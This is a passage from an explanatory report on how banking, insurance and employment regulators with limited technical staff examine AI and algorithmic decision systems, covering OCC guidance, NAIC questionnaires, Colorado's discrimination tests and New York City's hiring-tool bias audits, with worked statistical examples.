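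The statistical method is a regression on approvals, which needs a specialist and usually hundreds of applications. A simple version fits this equation to the bank's decisions:

log-odds of approval = k + b × credit score + c × debt-to-income ratio + g × group

Here "group" is 1 for applicants in the group that may face discrimination and 0 for everyone else. If g is zero, group membership makes no difference for applicants with the same credit scores and debts. Suppose the specialist estimates g at −0.4 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is 2.7 standard errors from zero. If g were really zero, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero less than 1 per cent of the time.

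If g is −0.4 and an applicant outside the group has a 50 per cent chance of approval, a group member with the same finances has a 40 per cent chance. For a much stronger applicant, the chance falls only from 95 to 93 per cent, so it makes sense to compare borderline files. The regression cannot prove discrimination by itself. If the bank also considered how long applicants had held their jobs and the specialist left that out of the regression, g may partly reflect differences in job tenure.

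The specialist also needs to know who belongs to which group. Mortgage lenders must collect data on race and ethnicity, but the law generally stops other lenders from asking. For personal loans, analysts have often had to estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, which adds error.

Both methods work best on decisions that people make. A conventional model that does not use race as an input gives the same score to two applicants with identical data, so comparing their files will reveal nothing wrong with the score. A regression that properly accounts for all the model's inputs will usually find nothing either. These methods can still catch unequal treatment around the model, for example if loan officers overrule its refusals more often for white applicants. They are much weaker when the model relies on something closely linked to race, such as which college an applicant attended.

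Lawyers would analyse the college example as disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Federal examiners have largely stopped looking for disparate impact, though they still look for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. That July the OCC told its examiners to stop examining for it, and the FDIC removed it from its examination manual soon afterwards. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, moved to rewrite that regulation so that the Act would not cover disparate impact.

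Disparate impact is still part of the law. The Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. One allegation was that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at applicants' colleges, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. If a national bank used the same variable today, an OCC examiner would have little reason to pursue it without signs that the bank meant to exclude people.

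### AI questions in routine examinations

By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in ordinary examinations, according to three unnamed sources in a Reuters story that The Daily Record also ran as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked whether AI tools could access or infer data they were not supposed to have, who had authority to shut a system down, and what the bank would do if a supplier had a security breach. One source said AI now came up in every examination.

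By October, three US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Examiners asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Meanwhile, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

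These accounts rest on a few anonymous sources and describe examiners' questions but not their findings. A generalist can put the questions to any bank, but the answers are harder to check. A bank may truthfully report that it has a "kill switch" for an AI system that it has never used. A record of a drill would be better evidence, especially if it showed how long the shutdown took and how the bank served its customers in the meantime.

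State regulators have tried to standardise such questions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, many of them small, so the guide could affect more examinations than anything the OCC publishes. Common questions should help examiners who see AI systems only occasionally, and they let a state compare banks. The risk tiers may matter more at a small bank, where an examiner could spend a day on a low-risk chatbot and miss the software that approves loans.

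The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has also set up an AI advisory group with members from universities, the financial industry and nonprofit organisations. The group gives small state agencies access to expertise they could not afford to hire. Its advisers can help supervisors understand AI in general, but supervisors still need specialists to test a particular bank's system. Advisers from the financial industry may also have an interest in how strict the supervisors are.

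### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported that the OCC considered it the first guidance of its kind. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", a term it took from an executive order of autumn 2026, for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The title may therefore mislead readers who know the term from AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than people.

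The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, which the agencies had left out of their April guidance on model risk. It is more detailed than that guidance but no more binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance anyway. Banks also have reason to read the framework to learn what their examiners might ask.

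The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each come under two pillars. The questions in the table are examples of what an examiner might ask, not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may the agent never take? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | If the output is wrong, who suffers, and can the bank undo it? |
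| Control | Human controls (approval or monitoring by a person); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | Who can stop an action before it takes effect? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive is accountable for the system? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would the bank carry on if it switched the system off? |
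| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | When did someone independent last test the controls? |

A generalist can make progress on most of the sixteen with documents and interviews. Testing, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and model risk management are the most likely to need a specialist. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests why. Under the framework, a bank may adapt its validation to systems that respond differently to the same input, or that a supplier updates continuously. Its monitoring may have to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

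Re-running a case is a less reliable test for a language model than for a conventional scoring model. If a scoring model gives a different answer the second time, something has changed, but a language model's answers may vary in normal operation. An examiner would need to repeat each case many times and decide how much variation is acceptable. If a system makes a dangerous mistake on one run in 200, a single run will miss it 99.5 per cent of the time. Even 200 runs will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, assuming the runs are independent.

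The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and disclosed this in a footnote, which says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. The disclosure is welcome, but as is usual with process evidence, it records that a review took place, not how thorough it was. The footnote also does not identify the AI system or the passages it helped write. Using AI for drafting carries some risk here because more than 2,500 examiners may rely on the text when they question banks.

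### A payments agent and a drafting model

The OCC suggests that how a bank classifies its AI uses may depend on the potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how far the system's permissions extend.

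Suppose the simple agent pays invoices whenever they match a purchase order. It makes 20,000 payments a day, averaging $400 each. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the bank sends 20 wrong payments a day, worth about $8,000 in total, and may not get all the money back. A criminal who learned to forge a matching invoice could take much more. The agent would rank high because it moves money without human approval, even though a generalist could understand all its rules. The April guidance would probably not cover it, since it excludes both agentic AI and simple rule-based software.

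With human-in-the-loop control, a person approves each payment before the agent makes it. At 30 seconds each, approvals would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. With human-on-the-loop control, someone monitors the agent and can intervene. The bank could combine the two by requiring approval for payments above $10,000 or to new recipients, and halting the agent automatically if the day's total exceeds a limit. An examiner with no technical training can find out who set those limits, who can change them and whether the bank has tested the halt.

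The drafting model might be an advanced language model that writes internal memos. Nobody can fully explain how it produces its text, but it would still rank low if a person reads each draft and can discard it. That ranking could become wrong even if the technology stays the same. If the memos summarise loan applications, and busy loan officers start deciding from the summaries alone, the model is influencing credit decisions. A bank following the OCC's suggestions would reassess the model after a material change, but it would first have to notice that officers were using it differently. The examiner could ask officers how often they open the original application and check their answers against the system's logs. If officers accept 99 per cent of the drafts within seconds, they probably aren't really reviewing them.

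Ranking systems by the consequences of failure suits regulators with few engineers, because a generalist can work out what happens when a payment goes to the wrong person. The ranking is less useful for judging how likely that is. Technical sophistication affects how likely a system is to fail and sometimes makes failures harder to predict, so a specialist still has to decide whether the controls on a high-ranking system are good enough.

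### The August 2026 rule on supervisory findings

An examiner who finds weak controls may now have less power to get them fixed. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule on when examiners can formally demand correction. The OCC (2026) explained in a bulletin that examiners must prioritise material financial risks over "concerns related to policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

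Examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention on either of two grounds. The first is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation, though the OCC intends to act only on substantive violations. The second is a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be reasonably likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

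For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to act on it or show it to the board, and examiners may not require an action plan or track whether the bank responded. The rule also limits lookbacks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). In bank supervision, a lookback usually means reviewing past transactions to find errors or harm. A bank would have to do this to identify applicants whom a faulty model had refused.

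The agencies reasonably argue that examiners can spend too much time on paperwork. A supervisor who is unsure how a model works may ask for another policy document because it is easy to prove that one is missing. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, argued that fear of making mistakes leads supervisors to rely more on checklists. It also described supervision as labour-intensive while agencies are losing staff. If examiners are scarce, it makes sense to direct them to the problems that could cause a bank to fail.

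Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 supports more than one conclusion. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, according to the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor. The agencies can reasonably argue that a long list of findings distracts from the few that matter, in this case the bank's exposure to rising interest rates and its dependence on depositors who could withdraw their money quickly. But the Federal Reserve's own review also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they had identified, and weaker demands would not have helped with that.

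The rule also has procedural advantages. Banks get one standard from two agencies, and examiners must base their decisions on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The OCC published its manual on these demands for the first time, so outsiders can read examiners' instructions. The OCC tailors its demands to a bank's size and complexity, which should spare community banks paperwork designed for much larger ones.

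With AI, examiners can often get only process evidence. If a bank rents a language model from a supplier, neither the bank nor the examiner may be able to inspect its internals. A new agent has little history, and its worst failures may be too rare to appear in a few months of records. The examiner can still ask for the list of permissions, the test results, the contract and the log of interventions. If the bank has none of these, their absence is a serious warning about how it manages the system, but it is not yet a financial loss. Law360 reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has made a broader version of this objection.

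Much of the OCC's own framework concerns process evidence of this kind. If examiners use it to ask for a record of permitted uses or a test of the shutdown procedure and the bank has none, they may be able to respond only with an observation the bank can ignore. The proposed guidance on outside suppliers also places less emphasis on process. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) quotes the agencies' wish to move away from "process-driven approaches". It also notes that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, which gives banks some reason to keep checking those suppliers.

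An examiner could argue that the payments agent's missing limits would eventually lead to material losses, and would have a decent chance of meeting the new standard. The argument is much harder for a model that wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy people, because the applicants bear most of the harm and the bank's finances may hardly suffer. Unless the examiner can prove a substantive violation of law, the finding may be only an observation.

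Another problem is that an enormous loss may not threaten a large bank. JPMorgan's derivatives loss of about $6 billion in 2012 was roughly 3 per cent of its equity, and the bank still made a record annual profit. Suppose an OCC examiner in January 2012 had questioned the hurried approval of the new risk model. Under the 2026 standard, the bank could have replied that no plausible error in the model would materially harm its financial condition. The examiner might have persuaded the bank otherwise by pointing to the size of the trading position, but would have had to do so before anyone knew about the losses.

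The agencies could reduce this problem by stating that missing controls on a high-consequence AI system are enough to show a likely material harm, even if no loss has occurred. They could also count examiners' observations about AI and compare them with later failures. This could help show whether banks fix problems without being required to, although the ban on tracking banks' responses will make that difficult to determine.

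## Insurance regulators: standard questionnaires, prescribed tests and hired specialists

Congress left most insurance regulation to the states in 1945, and the United States has no federal insurance supervisor comparable to the OCC. Each state has its own insurance department, and many are small. A department may have to review a car insurer's pricing model one month and a health insurer's system for approving treatment the next.

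States conduct two main kinds of examination. Financial examiners check whether an insurer can pay its claims, and market conduct examiners check how it treats customers. AI can matter to both. A model that underestimates repair costs might leave an insurer short of money, and might also lead it to underpay people whose cars need repair.

### The commissioners' questionnaire

State regulators develop shared standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, under which insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. It then drafted a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners find out what insurers actually do. NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0 in August under the new name AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. This version has four parts.

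| Part | What the insurer provides | What depends on the insurer's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A | Counts of AI systems and models in 12 named areas, such as underwriting and claims, and a list of models with their risk levels | Often, how large a financial effect must be to count |
| Exhibit B | An account of its AI governance, as a narrative or a checklist | Which documents show that a control exists |
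| Exhibit C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limitations, its supplier and the date of its last test | Which models are high-risk |
| Exhibit D | The data behind its models, from driving behaviour to voice analysis, and where the data came from | How far to press suppliers for details |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether to go further. If a car insurer reports three claims models that directly affect consumers, one of them generative, an examiner reviewing claims might request the governance programme, then the Exhibit C details for the generative model. If that model analyses callers' voices, the examiner could use Exhibit D to find out who supplied the data. The examiner could stop after Exhibit A and carry on with an ordinary claims examination if the insurer used AI only for marketing.

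Examiners can use their judgement about when to request the later parts, because no score or fixed answer triggers them. BCBSA, which represents Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers, objected that an earlier draft was unclear about when a regulator should ask for more. The NAIC has since added an example much like the marketing one, but no general rule, so two states could treat identical answers differently.

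The NAIC defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as an AI decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. An insurer that believes its model is lawful could therefore honestly report no risk of such outcomes, even though the examiner may be trying to find out whether the model is lawful. The model list in Exhibit A helps because an examiner can pick a model that the insurer ranked as low-risk and ask why.

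### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states began trying the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), most chose between one and ten insurers, and two chose more. Health insurers were the least common type. Some states asked the questions during examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate survey. The regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences and received training in data science.

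By June the states had reported that insurers' use of AI varied widely, that some questions and definitions needed clarifying, and that working together had been invaluable. In their public updates through August, they did not say how many faults they had found in insurers' models or how many customers those faults had affected, so the pilot does not yet show whether the questions help regulators find problems.

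The companies' answers led to changes in the questions. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the revisions, explains that regulators now explicitly request a model inventory, a request that earlier versions only implied. Insurers completing the checklist must also give the document and page number that support each answer, so a generalist can turn to the page and check whether the control is there.

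It is hard to tell whether human review of an AI system happens in practice. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told regulators in August that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. Insurers mostly said this in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation. Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Asking for such an example suits a department without engineers, because a claims examiner can follow one overturned decision from start to finish.

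Imsirovic also warned that a weakness at one supplier could affect many insurers at once, while each insurer sees only its own dependence on that supplier. If 40 insurers name the same supplier in Exhibit C, regulators can see the concentration, provided their confidentiality laws let them share the answers.

Version 5.0 is a draft. The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn and scheduled the working group to consider a final version at its national meeting in November 2026. NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists that session for 16 November. Even if the final version is adopted, states would not have to use the questionnaire, because the exhibits are optional for regulators. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that California was still asking insurers about their use of AI that month and planning a public workshop.

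### Colorado's law and its governance rule

Colorado has gone further than asking questions with a 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, that bars insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. External consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records, is information that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional factors.

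Under the law, data or a model discriminates unfairly only if it correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. The outcome must also exceed any reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance risk. A life insurer may therefore charge smokers more even if smoking is more common in one group. It would have more trouble defending a score based on shopping habits if the score raised one group's premiums without predicting deaths.

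The state's insurance division first implemented the law through a governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, which has applied to life insurers since November 2023. The division extended it to private car insurers and health benefit plans in October 2025. An insurer that uses external data must have its board or a board committee oversee its governance programme, and must make senior managers accountable for it. It must also keep an inventory of its data sources and models, document its tests for unfair discrimination, monitor models for deterioration, and have a process for choosing suppliers and handling complaints. It must report its compliance to the division.

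All of this is process evidence, which a small department can review. The rule requires insurers to describe how they test for discrimination, but it does not set a common test or a result they must achieve.

### The draft test for racial differences

In September 2023, the division proposed a common test in a draft regulation on life insurance underwriting. It had not adopted the draft by October 2025, when it extended the governance rule. The thresholds below are therefore proposals, unlike the governance duties, which are law.

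Under the draft, a life insurer would estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who had applied since it began using external data. It would then run a regression, like those fair-lending specialists use, to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. The insurer could adjust for age, sex, tobacco use, policy type and amount of cover. It would have to test further if a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points.

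A second regression would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover. A statistically significant difference of at least 5 per cent would trigger further testing. In any further testing, the insurer would look for the external data that contributed to the gap.

Fixed thresholds suit a regulator with few statisticians, because anyone can check whether a gap of 5.6 percentage points exceeds a limit of 5. But the approval threshold can allow large relative differences. If an insurer refuses 5 per cent of white applicants and 9 per cent of Black applicants, the gap is four percentage points and the insurer can stop testing, even though it refuses Black applicants at nearly twice the rate.

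The short list of adjustments is also debatable because it leaves out most medical conditions, so a gap may partly reflect health differences that the insurer can lawfully consider. But adjusting for everything in the model could hide any discrimination the model caused, as with lending models. The draft handles this reasonably well by treating a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

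### Estimating race from name and address

Life insurers do not generally know their applicants' race, and Colorado's law does not require them to ask. The draft called for a method known as Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which combines three clues:

P(race given names and address) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(first name given race) × P(neighbourhood given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for each group, then scales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. The surname and neighbourhood figures come from the census, and the first-name figures come from mortgage applications, where lenders record race.

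Suppose, for simplicity, that every applicant is either Black or white. If 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, the odds that the applicant is Black start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, which doubles the odds. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.03 per cent of the state's Black residents and 0.01 per cent of its white residents, which triples the odds. The final odds are about 2.6 to 1, a 72 per cent chance that the applicant is Black.

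The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true. It can give wrong results for people who take a spouse's surname, and the draft's four categories did not include a separate one for American Indians.

Errors of this kind can bias the test in either direction. Suppose a life insurer approves 82 per cent of its 1,000 Black applicants and 90 per cent of its 7,800 white applicants, a true gap of eight points. The analyst assigns each applicant to the more likely group and misclassifies 600 people. The table gives the approval rates in two situations, both consistent with that gap.

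| Applicants | Number | Approved, if errors are unrelated to approval | Approved, if errors follow neighbourhood wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, classed as Black | 600 | 82% | 78% |
| Black, classed as white | 400 | 82% | 88% |
| White, classed as Black | 200 | 90% | 80% |
| White, classed as white | 7,600 | 90% | 90.3% |
| **Gap the analyst measures** | | **5.6 points** | **11.7 points** |

If the errors are unrelated to approval, each estimated group includes some people from other groups, which makes the groups look more alike. The measured gap is then 70 per cent of the true one, so a true gap of seven points would be measured as 4.9, below Colorado's proposed threshold.

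Errors in assigning race may distort the measured gap. The method is more likely to mistake Black applicants for white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods, which are often richer. If richer applicants are also healthier and are approved more often, the people left in the estimated Black group will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the gap will look too large. An analyst can use the 72 per cent as a weight instead of assigning the applicant to one group, but weighting has its own biases.

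An insurer cannot tell from the estimates alone whether its result is too high or too low. It could ask a sample of customers to state their race voluntarily and compare the answers with the estimates, although those who reply may not be typical. A regulator that adopts a threshold without requiring such a check may investigate the wrong insurers.

### Specialists at the insurer's expense

A department that cannot run these tests itself can hire outside specialists. The NAIC's Model Law on Examinations, which states have enacted in their own versions, lets a commissioner retain actuaries, accountants, lawyers and other specialists as examiners. The insurer under examination pays their reasonable costs. The specialists work under the commissioner's legal powers, so they can demand data that an ordinary consultant could only request.

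Suppose an insurer reports a gap of 4.6 points. The commissioner could appoint a statistician to obtain the original applications, estimate race again and repeat the regression. The statistician might discover that the insurer had left out people who withdrew after an automated system gave them a discouraging quote. The commissioner would probably not learn this from a questionnaire or the insurer's summary.

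If the work took 200 hours at $300 an hour, the bill would be $60,000. That is 0.003 per cent of annual premiums for an insurer that collects $2 billion a year, but 0.6 per cent for one that collects $10 million. The expense to small insurers is a good reason to reserve such work for models that could do serious harm.

The insurer pays the specialist, but the commissioner chooses the specialist, sets the task and receives the report. The insurer therefore cannot dismiss a specialist whose findings it dislikes. This solves a common problem with private audits, in which the client chooses the auditor and can choose a more agreeable one the next year.

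The model law bars examiners who have a conflict of interest or a financial stake in the insurer, but it lets commissioners retain independent actuaries, accountants and similar professionals who sometimes work for the insurers they examine. The exception is practical, since few people understand both insurance and machine learning, and most of them earn their living from insurers. Still, a specialist who hopes for a contract from the same company next year may be reluctant to embarrass it. Requiring specialists to disclose past clients and barring them from working for the insurer for a year or two after the examination would help.

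A specialist who bills by the hour gains from a longer examination, and the department has little reason to object because it isn't paying. Agreeing on a scope and budget in advance limits this problem. The department also needs at least one employee who can tell good technical work from bad. Otherwise it has to trust its contractor just as it would have had to trust the insurer's experts. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC told regulators in March 2026 that oversight requires enough expertise in the departments as well as at the insurers.

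### What insurers and consumer advocates object to

Insurers that operate nationally worry about answering similar questions for a dozen states. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, asked the NAIC in July 2026 to let companies send the same submission to several states. Version 5.0 partly meets this request. If an insurer has already given the information to any state, it can say so, and regulators "may accept" the earlier answer if it is still current. They are not required to, so a company could still have to answer twice.

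The council also wanted separate labels for the parts meant for financial and for market conduct examinations. In December 2025, regulators had discussed splitting the questionnaire. Matt Gendron of Rhode Island favored a single version, arguing that financial risk and consumer harm are inseparable, and an NAIC official cited "the lack of regulatory resources" as another reason not to split it, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026).

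Confidentiality matters to insurers because an inventory of pricing models would interest competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers. Pennsylvania's and Iowa's commissioners replied in March that they would use the questionnaire under their financial analysis and examination powers, which keep the answers confidential. That is a good answer for those two states, but the protection depends on each state's law, and a department that sends the questions as an informal survey may be able to promise less confidentiality.

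The complaint about workload centres on Exhibit D, which the life insurers want the NAIC to delete, or at least restrict to high-risk models, because someone has to compile the data sources by hand. The NAIC kept it but removed a repetitive column and told regulators to tailor it to the examination. Restricting it to high-risk models would save work, but the insurer decides which models are high-risk, and an unusual data source can be the reason to rate a model as riskier.

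Insurers also asked the NAIC to exclude generalized linear models, an extension of ordinary regression that they have long used to set prices. The life insurers argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already understand them. The NAIC replied that the models can still discriminate unfairly, and gave them their own columns in Exhibit A so that an examiner can set them aside. This seems a sensible compromise, since a readable formula can still result in higher prices for people because of where they live.

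Eight trade groups had objected that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for the companies they chose, with no set duration and possible penalties, according to Hilton (2025), *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The complaint about duration was fair, but regulators would have learned little about unwilling insurers from a pilot that was voluntary for companies. Life insurers also feared that the questions would indirectly become new requirements, and the chair agreed to revise the wording, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Exhibit B now states that it creates no new requirements.

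Consumer advocates think the questionnaire demands too little. Critics quoted in *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance" and its relationship with the industry too close. They object more specifically to self-reporting. The insurer counts its own models, ranks their risks and describes its own tests, so a careless or dishonest company can look much like a careful one. Groups such as the Center for Economic Justice have long urged regulators to test what happens to consumers instead.

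Regulators can defend the questionnaire as only a supplement to an examination, in which they can demand the underlying records and penalise false answers, but this defence is convincing only where someone checks the answers. Colorado's draft would produce evidence of outcomes, but the insurer would still run the test and report the result. A commissioner could deter misreporting fairly cheaply by choosing a few insurers at random each year and hiring specialists, at those insurers' expense, to repeat their tests from the original applications.

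## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Colorado's draft test, by contrast, would have insurers measure their own results. Employers in New York must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

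The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Most of its work concerns matters such as deceptive sales practices and unpaid wages. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department has acknowledged its limited technical capability. In principle, the law suits such an agency because private auditors do the calculations and anyone can read the results.

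### Which tools the law covers

New York City's audit requirement covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion decisions, including screening applicants. The city's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives examples of the three ways a tool can meet the second condition. The employer may rely on the tool alone, as when résumé software determines who gets an interview. The employer may give the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Or the employer may use the score to overrule staff, for instance if they choose ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those it rates a poor fit.

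An employer can avoid the second of these fairly easily. The law applies if a software score counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30 per cent each. If the employer weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs either of the other factors and the law does not apply, although the score may still decide who gets the job.

The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to register or explain it to anyone. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two companies can therefore use the same product and have different legal duties. An applicant would be protected by an audit at one company but not the other, and would have no way of knowing why. Banks also decide which of their systems count as models, but bank examiners visit regularly and can question the list, whereas employers in New York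 can expect no such visits.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median of everyone in the sample. The auditor then compares the groups:

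impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex and race.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. A ratio of 0.84 would pass. The rule doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 200 applicants, a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least as large as 50% against 42% about one time in four. With 20,000 applicants and the same rates, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, but the ratio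 would still be 0.84.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Because the auditor has no criterion to apply and no conclusion to reach, the "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense.

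The scoring rate can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above it. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the published audit would not have to include that figure.

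### Data, auditors and notices

An audit should use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Employers that use the same product can pool their records. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets the auditor decide what counts as significant and requires only an explanation of where any test data came from.

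The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's supplier, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The employer or supplier can still choose the auditor.

The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, although a general notice on the company's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. Applicants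 not covered by those laws have no right to a human review.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the possible total is unclear. Wright and colleagues put the maximum for a single continuing violation at $547,500 a year.

### Forty applicants with no recorded sex

Many applicants decline to give their sex or race. The auditor may not estimate either one from other information, whereas Colorado's draft would have life insurers estimate race that way. This avoids estimation errors, but the auditor has to leave these applicants out of the ratios.

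In the example, suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and there are x applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be as low as s ÷ (n + x) or as high as (s + x) ÷ (n + x). For women, n is 100, s is 42 and x is 40, so the rate could be anywhere from 30 to 59 per cent.

| Who the 40 applicants were | Women's rate | Men's rate | Impact ratio |
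|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 42% | 50% | 0.84 for women |
| 40 women, all rejected | 30% | 50% | 0.60 for women |
| 20 women, 5 of them selected, and 20 men, 10 of them selected | 39% | 50% | 0.78 for women |
| 40 women, all selected | 59% | 50% | 0.85 for men |

If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio falls to 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold. If all 40 were women whom it selected, women are selected at a higher rate than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the more ordinary case in the third row also puts the ratio below four-fifths. The published figure of 0.84 is consistent with all three cases.

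The auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the 40 the tool selected, which the law does not require. If the tool selected none, for example, the last row is impossible.

### Looking for audits as a job seeker would

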